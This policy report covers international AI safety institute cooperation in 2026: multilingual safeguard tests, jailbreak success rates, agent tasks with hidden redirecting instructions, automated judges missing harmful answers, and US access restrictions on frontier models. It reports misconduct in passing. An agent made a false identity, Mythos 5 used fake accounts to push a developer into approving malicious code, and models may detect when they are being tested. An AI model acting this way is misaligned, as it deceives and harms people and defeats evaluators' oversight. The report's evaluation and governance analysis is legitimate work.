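
The Network (NAAIMES under its new name) finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the customer (NAAIMES, 2026). It builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and covers choosing benchmarks, making scores comparable, bringing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. The members plan to turn to AI agents next.

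### A pilot with one American model

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran their first joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that each could run without asking Meta for special access. They used three benchmarks, and the American institute ran one of them, a set of exam questions, in 14 languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

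That result was about knowledge. A model that knows less in Swahili may be less useful to a Kenyan student. It could also be easier to talk into doing something harmful, but the pilot did not examine this.

### The same safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a larger exercise that ended in February 2025. The British institute ran a part on hacking, while Singapore and Japan led the part on languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how the language test worked:

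1. The institutes took 699 prompts from three published collections. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.
2. They translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Native speakers checked the machine translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
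3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Gemma 2 from Google.
4. A third language model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not and noted whether it was a refusal.
5. People at the institutes then marked the answers in their own languages. Where they disagreed with the judge, the human mark counted.

The report anonymises the two models' results. Across the languages, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results, including those for languages with relatively little training data.

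The models were much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the averages suggest. Jailbreaks worked best in every language, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. In Japan AISI's own test, which used 251 prompts, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a gap much too large to be chance. The other model's gap was smaller, with 33% in Japanese and 23% in English.

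English was not always the safest language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%. A developer who tests only in English can therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is in other languages.

### What Japanese and French testers noticed

The judge and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning but still gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one Japanese case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal issues but explained what the sample would need, and only the human marker objected.

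This matters more than a disagreement rate of 18.9% might suggest, as Japan AISI's detailed figures show. The table covers the Japanese answers on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |

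The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers, or 53%. A tester who relied on it would have reported that about 10% of one model's answers and 3% of the other's were unacceptable, when people rejected about 20% and 8%. It never rejected an answer that people accepted, so it could still serve as a first filter. However, the Japanese markers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

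The French testers found that the models' results in French and English differed by only about 1% on average. But the models scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher in French on private information, and 8 to 10 points higher in English on resisting jailbreaks. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", and the judge recorded this as a success even though the reply contained the password.

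An English speaker with a good translation could have caught that mistake, but catching other problems required someone who knew the language and the country. Models often refused indirectly in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, where a blunt "no" can sound rude. In Farsi, the judge overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. It also passed a Farsi answer in which the model declined to reveal defence secrets but suggested discussing them on Telegram, a messaging app popular with Farsi speakers.

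Even a perfect translation can change what a prompt tests. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* tested whether the model would help someone infringe copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would be legal there.

Human markers also disagreed with each other. The French marker thought one answer about disabling copyright protection gave usable instructions, while the English marker thought a very similar answer was too vague. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content. But few languages had more than a handful of markers, and the institutes mostly ran each test once, so the individual percentages are rough. The finding that an automated judge can miss half the harmful answers in Japanese is more important, and developers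 could easily check it on their current models.

### Testing agents together

In July 2025 the Network published a two-part test of AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both parts.

For the part on fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages and gave the agents simulated tools, such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the agent had an innocent job but came across a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but risky requests, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the hidden instruction, or asked for clarification when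 necessary.

The better agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. Both did much worse than the chatbots in the earlier exercise, although the models and tasks were different. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the failures include innocent tasks that an agent failed because it couldn't use the tools. In English, this happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks.

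Some agents noticed that the tools were simulated. One created a false identity for an American social security application, then advised using "such simulations responsibly". Testers can't tell whether it would have done the same with a real form.

Marking was also harder than for chatbots. One automated judge disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers.

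For the hacking part, AISI, the AI Office and Australia gave two open-weight models 119 puzzles and ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and making the output more random lowered one model's score. Extra attempts made the results more reliable up to about five attempts, but helped much less after that.

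The teams also found little benefit in letting a model read and write more than a million tokens. Nine months later, however, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network. The joint test's finding was correct for the two models it covered, but a tester who applied the same limit to newer models would have badly underestimated them. The Network will need to revise its guidance on agents often for the same reason.

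### Who did the work

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The table shows the four bodies and Singapore.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Co-led; ran tests | Led hacking part; ran tests | Led hacking part; ran tests |
| USA | Co-led; ran tests in 14 languages | Commented on hacking results | Did not take part |
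| EU AI Office | Role not recorded | Joined discussions and commented on hacking results | Ran hacking tests |
| Japan | Role not recorded | Co-led language part; translated; ran own tests | Translated and marked Japanese |
| Singapore | Co-led; ran tests | Led language part; ran tests | Led fraud and leaks part; ran tests |

Singapore contributed more than its size would suggest, leading part of every exercise and building much of the software and marking guidance. The United States became less involved, although the teams in July 2025 used a version of one hacking benchmark that CAISI had prepared.

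Kenya and Canada have no recorded role in running a model. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and set the marking rules. Adan and colleagues argue that such countries take part without gaining the ability to test a model on their own. They want every participant to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

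The evidence comes from published documents, which don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is rich and has strong AI researchers, so it may have preferred to work on translation. Dividing the work is also efficient, since ten institutes don't each need to build a testing platform. But Kenya would struggle to repeat the test on next year's models if Singapore had other priorities. The automated judges were also least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili.

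A government can take part before it has many specialists of its own. Australia drew on a national research agency, a university and three smaller organisations for the language exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

### Agreements between two countries

The closest partnership has been between Britain and the United States. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together, carry out at least one joint exercise and consider exchanging staff. That autumn their institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the findings together. The American team found that Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking tasks and o1 solved 45%.

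Those scores are now out of date, but the method was valuable because two teams with different tests could catch each other's mistakes, and the developer got one set of findings to act on. The institutes worked together again in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to become public. Allies can work together more easily on such a model than on an unreleased American one, because no American company's secrets are at stake.

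Japan and the United States began by comparing their guidance for companies. NIST and Japan AISI produced a "crosswalk", a table that matches the terms and recommendations in one country's guidance with those in the other's. Japan AISI lists it among its activities for 2024. NIST's risk management framework and Japan's guidelines for business both recommend that companies identify risks and put someone in charge of them, but they organise the advice differently. A company that has followed the Japanese guidelines can use the table to see what an American customer might still ask for. This saves duplicate work, but it doesn't give either government new information about a model.

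The United States signed technology agreements with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan in October. Under both, CAISI would work with its counterpart on measurement and standards for AI, and the British agreement also mentioned exchanging staff. These provisions were small parts of broad deals that also covered subjects such as nuclear energy and quantum computing. In December, Washington paused the British deal because of trade disputes. The joint test of Kimi K3 seven months later suggests that the two institutes could keep working together even while their governments argued about trade.

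The AI Office's best-documented work with AISI and Japan AISI took place inside the Network. In the agent test, the Office ran hacking evaluations under AISI's lead and helped analyse the transcripts. Closer links may make companies less candid with AISI, because what they tell it could reach a regulator.

Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits both governments to work on compatible standards, regular exchanges about frontier models and more information sharing. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they can send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the USA, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Network's mission statement provides no such trusted channel for secret material. Neither Japan nor the EU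 belongs to the Five Eyes.

### Wider agreements in autumn 2026

In September 2026 a group of leaders from more than 30 mostly European countries, headed by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They asked for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI passed certain thresholds.

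Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the tests but doubts the need for a central institution. He points to the internet, where separate bodies set technical standards and hand out addresses, and none governs the whole. He thinks governments would do better to build up many connected centres of expertise. The comparison works well for test methods, which institutes can adopt one by one. But internet standards spread largely because people want to connect to each other, whereas a developer may gain by ignoring a safety standard, so the comparison is less useful for stopping a dangerous release.

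A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan, France and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither the United States nor the EU as a body signed it. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and named the Network as a way to make results more comparable.

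They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. This would be an improvement, since results are now spread across many websites in different formats. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training. But the text sets no deadline, and it requires developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

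When Britain leads the G20 in 2027, Andy Burnham wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the four principles he gave MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own.

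UK AISI described its approach in October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to work out good practice with developers first and let formal standards follow. The work covers risks that arise while a company is still developing a model, and that ordinary pre-release tests come too late to catch. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements, but a voluntary standard can later become binding in practice if a regulator such as the AI Office expects companies to follow it, or if a bank refuses to buy from those that don't.

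### How much the cooperation has achieved

The Network's most useful products are its test methods and the evidence of where they fail. The language exercise, for example, gave developers reason to doubt that an automated judge works as well in Japanese as in English. The members have also put their translated prompts online, where any company can use them.

The Network has had much less influence over what companies do. It can't require a developer to provide a model, fix a flaw or delay a release, and its members don't have to act on a joint finding. The members would say this was never its job. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, said in December 2025 that the focus would be on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". That is reasonable for a technical body, especially one whose members disagree about regulation. Somebody else then has to decide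 what to do about the test results, and so far only the EU among the four can force a developer to comply.

The Network's publications suggest that members also share little confidential evidence through it. The joint exercises relied mainly on published benchmarks, and the models named in the reports were open-weight. Canada's institute defends some secrecy in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. The risks of misuse and of models training on the test questions are good reasons for not telling the public, but they don't explain why Japan, for instance, shouldn't see a British result that affects Japanese hospitals. The more likely obstacles are agreements with developers, rules on classified material and the risk of leaks when ten governments share information.

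The United States remains a member of the Network. NIST promoted the February 2026 paper, the Network's guide builds on American work, and American testers joined AISI in examining Kimi K3. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, therefore goes a little too far when it says that the Network "has frayed" and that its coordinating role has become increasingly nominal since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

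The critics are right about the joint tests, though. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise later than July 2025. The models tested for hacking in the July 2025 exercise could solve few professional-level puzzles, while by the end of 2026 the best closed models could take over a simulated company network. The members continue to agree on how to test, but individual institutes or pairs of institutes now run the most important tests.

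## Where national interests pull the institutes apart

Nearly all the closed models that the institutes most want to test are American, so a foreign institute's access depends on the US government as well as on the developer. During 2026 the US government began to decide which foreigners could use the newest models. By September its limits also applied to AISI, American testers' closest partner.

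### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is the public version, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved partners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

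The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow trick, which was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company had seen the trick expose a few minor, already known weaknesses that other models could also find. It added that the US government and AISI had both helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. But a senior official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had been unwilling to deal with the problem.

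The June order may have been partly punishment, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But fear of what the models could do seems to have been at least part of the reason, because the White House soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI and the administration both considered that model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

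The Department of Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release.

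*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC's sources claimed in July that the government now had to approve the companies' lists of early partners. An official denied this, saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company that is free to choose its partners may still ask the government first if it knows that the government could quickly issue a new export order.

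### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the September request

In early June, Anthropic had about 200 Mythos partner organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. On 1 September, it launched Mythos 5.1 and offered it only to American organisations. AISI did not get the model, although it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

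In a bland public reply, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". British officials presumably did not want to quarrel in public with a company whose goodwill they needed. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

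On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was normal because "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

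*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies released all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Donald Trump at the United Nations in New York.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Much of this story comes from unnamed sources, so the table separates what people with direct knowledge have said or done publicly from what journalists learned privately.

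| Event in 2026 | On the public record | Known only from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| June export order | Anthropic's statement; Lutnick's later confirmation that it had ended | Why officials lost trust in Anthropic |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's limited launch; Altman's public complaint about the process | How the White House compared it with Mythos |
| Mythos 5.1 kept from AISI | Anthropic's announcement that only US organisations could have it | Whether the White House had asked for this |
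| September request | No statement by a named American official | The request, its author and its reason; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| October reversal | AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November | The decision itself and the lobbying behind it |

Anthropic may have held Mythos 5.1 back because of the White House request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents the request as the reason, but nobody has published its date, and the model came out more than three weeks before the request was first reported. Politico wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

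The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, a figure British commentators tend to repeat, but that is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, relied on The Telegraph alone for news of the reversal, and neither the White House nor the two companies had responded to it. The best confirmation came a month later, when OpenAI gave AISI its four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

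### The American case for going first

Like Executive Order 14409, the September request was meant to give American defenders time to repair their systems before others could use a new model. It was sensible to worry about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates it and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest hacking abilities of any models the company had released.

The administration also feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse such models, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. No government lets an ally inspect a new weapon before its own armed forces have seen it. Each additional organisation that can use a model with its safeguards switched off adds to the risk that a password leaks or an employee turns out to be a spy.

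US officials could also have cited AISI's own record as a reason to let Americans go first. In July, agents in an AISI test went beyond their task and targeted real people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. American companies had similar accidents, however.

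Britain also benefits from some of this. If the American review finds a flaw in widely used software and the manufacturer fixes it, the hospital in Leeds gets the fix too.

The argument supports an American test much better than it supports delaying the British one. AISI's testers don't sell or release the model, and they normally access it on the developer's computers without holding its weights. The greater danger may be theft from the developers themselves, which excluding AISI would not prevent. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' security could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

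AISI also does not have to wait for the US government to finish testing. In 2024 the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the same period. The official's claim that the US had followed this policy "with every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Fable's safeguards before the June launch, unless the Americans had also gone first then without disclosing it.

### What Washington risked losing

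The country that reviews a model first can easily be the only one to review it before release. If the American review takes 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, AISI gets no time to examine it beforehand.

Suppose American testers have a 70% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw and British testers, using different methods, have a 50% chance. If the two results are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, so together they find it 85% of the time, compared with 70% without AISI. The real gain would be smaller, because the institutes share software and probably some blind spots. It would still cost the US government little, since British taxpayers pay for the second test.

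The Mythos 5 evaluation shows what a second tester adds. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. The first explanation would reassure customers and the second would alarm them, so a developer left to evaluate itself might never have published the second.

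The loss would hurt American testers too. CAISI has far fewer staff than AISI and has used AISI's simulated networks. The NSA can do much of the classified testing for hacking, but it has no obvious advantage in studying whether models deceive their operators. If AISI could not rely on access to new American models, Britain would have less reason to keep paying for this work.

The political damage may last longer than the restriction did. An ally that has lost access once has a reason to pass its own laws, buy from another supplier or build a substitute, and the US government wants none of these. The September request therefore strengthened the case for the foreign regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist.

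### Why the White House may have reversed its request

The Telegraph attributes it to Narayan's lobbying. That is plausible, but this explanation flatters the British government. Ministers rarely persuade another country to give up something it values, and succeed more often when the other side has little to lose.

By October the White House had less to lose. The models linked to the request had been on public sale for nearly three weeks, so AISI could use the public versions. The politics of AI safety in Washington was also changing after the summer's incidents. On 9 October, two days before The Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents. Since the administration was demanding more information about dangerous behaviour, it had less reason to turn away an institute that would test models for free.

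Of the games described earlier, the dispute looks more like a disagreement over how to share a test facility than like a race. Both governments wanted the models tested but disagreed about who should test them first. Washington gave up a few weeks of exclusive knowledge, and London regained the access that much of AISI's work depends on. London needed the arrangement much more than Washington did, so Washington could suspend it with little harm to itself and could do so again. The bargain didn't settle any wider difference. Trump had recently presided over a self-regulation pact called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Butcher notes, while Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

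### What Brussels and Tokyo could get

For most of 2026, European and Japanese officials could buy the public versions of the leading American models like anyone else. The June order interrupted even that access, and Fable 5 was unavailable everywhere from 12 June until 1 July. A bank in Osaka that had built the model into its software received no warning and had no way to appeal.

A government can use a model's public version to test its safeguards, but learns much less about the model's underlying abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. On 1 September, the Japan AISI could have tried to break Fable 5.1's safeguards, but it could not have used Mythos 5.1 to measure what someone might do after breaking them, because Anthropic had limited that version to American organisations.

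Unlike Japan, the AI Office can legally demand access to a model on the European market. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, it should be easier for the Office to argue that it may examine the model underneath the public safeguards. So far, though, the Commission's known requests have been only for information and documents. American law could also block a demand for access. Under an order like the one in June, a company would break US export law if it let the Commission's European staff use the model. If it refused, it would risk a European fine, but it would almost certainly choose to pay that fine because breaking export law can lead to criminal charges.

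Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI of its own. The EU had begun to fund this before the June order. In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. Europe also has Mistral, whose models trail the best American ones. But the gigafactories will need advanced chips, and the leading designer, Nvidia, is American, so building them would make Europe more dependent on American hardware.

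Japan has tried to reduce the risk without talking about independence from Washington, which guarantees its defence. Since 2024 its economy ministry has paid for computing power for Japanese developers through its GENIAC programme. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic foundation model. Japan AISI also signed its memorandum with Anthropic, and the cabinet is working on a law that would cover foreign developers. These measures give Japan something to fall back on if it loses access to foreign models, but the domestic programmes are more likely to produce good Japanese-language systems for offices and hospitals than a frontier model that rivals Mythos.

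### China outside the Network

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not in the Network, although its companies make the leading open-weight models. It does have AI safety institutions. In February 2025 Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The Shanghai laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks, and a Chinese government standards committee added loss of control to its list of dangers in 2025. China also requires providers to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment concentrates on political content.

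It is harder to say which body would take part for China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that the association's main function has been to represent China abroad. An AISI tester who wanted to compare results would need a contact at a laboratory rather than in a delegation.

One argument for keeping the Network small is that its work can be misused. Hacking tasks can also serve as training material, and a description of a safeguard's weakness is close to instructions for beating it. Members already share little confidential evidence. If a strategic rival joined, they would share less, and the United States might well leave. British and American testers could also examine Kimi K3 without making China a member.

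The opposing argument is that the country with the weakest safeguards determines how well everyone is protected, so the allies can't supply effective safeguards without China. The allies learned how soon to worry by testing Kimi K3, but only its Chinese developer could have withheld the weights. A network that excludes China also can't change American officials' expectation that China will race.

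These arguments conflict less once we specify what the countries would share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that shared safety protocols and ways of verifying promises may be suitable topics. The table applies these three concerns to the institutes' work. Its last two rows go beyond the paper's conclusion and are this report's own judgement.

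| Topic | What a rival might gain | Share with China? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying, for example, how much computing a training run used | Little, if the method hides the model's details | Yes |
| Protocols for containing AI agents and reporting incidents | Little | Yes |
| Tests for hacking or biological weapons | Tasks on which to train a more dangerous model | General findings only |
| Unrepaired flaws in models or software | A means of attack | No |

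Rivals have cooperated selectively like this before. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would be sensible to keep the Network as it is for sensitive tests and to discuss verification and incident alerts with China elsewhere. The G20, where Burnham wants to agree his Manchester Compact, could be one venue because China is a member. Because verification doesn't require trust, it is more useful with China than with Japan.

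Like China, India is not among the Network's ten members, although it announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. Kenya is the only African member. The governments of India and the African countries outside the Network face the same downloadable models as members do, but have fewer specialists to help hospitals and banks prepare.

### Choices for countries without frontier developers

Diplomats use the term "middle powers" for countries that have real influence but can't match the United States or China. In AI, the term covers nearly every member of the Network. After September, people began to debate whether Britain could lead such a group. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, published *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* in October 2026 and *How the UK should push for safer AI* in December.

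One choice is to become useful to both the United States and China. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker on highly technical subjects because neither AI superpower created it. They want it to research verification with ARIA, Britain's advanced research agency, which fits well with the topics that rivals can share. But Beijing may not accept AISI as an honest broker, because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and AISI depends on American companies for the models it tests. Singapore might be more convincing, since it has led much of the Network's joint testing and has no American defence treaty.

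Another option is to bargain together. Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 760 million people between them, more than twice as many as the United States, and many of the richest customers for AI. Together they could make early testing a condition of sale. But each member would be tempted to waive the condition, because a country that did so would get the newest models first. And if the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company could not meet the condition even if it wanted to.

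The same countries have some influence over Washington, because advanced chips depend on them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use, and South Korea makes much of the memory. These countries could in principle ask for access to models in return for reliable supplies, but threatening to withhold supplies would hurt their own exporters and invite retaliation from a country that several of them rely on for defence. The dependence is worth raising quietly in a negotiation, but withholding supplies over a few weeks of testing would be reckless.

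They could also pool their money and build a frontier model. If the project succeeded, it would end their dependence more completely than the other options, and a public laboratory could open its training to inspectors from every member. But the project would cost tens of billions of pounds, start behind the leading developers and need chips from Nvidia. It would also add another competitor to a race that most of these governments say is already too fast.

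Governments can meanwhile prepare for losing access again. They can keep contracts with several developers, test every important system on a second model and repair their networks before the next powerful model appears. A hospital with a tested fallback would have got through the 19 days without Fable 5 fairly comfortably. The fallback might have to be an open-weight model, and the best of those are mostly Chinese, so some governments may end up depending on a rival instead of an ally. But a downloaded model, unlike a closed one, keeps working if its developer's government later restricts access.
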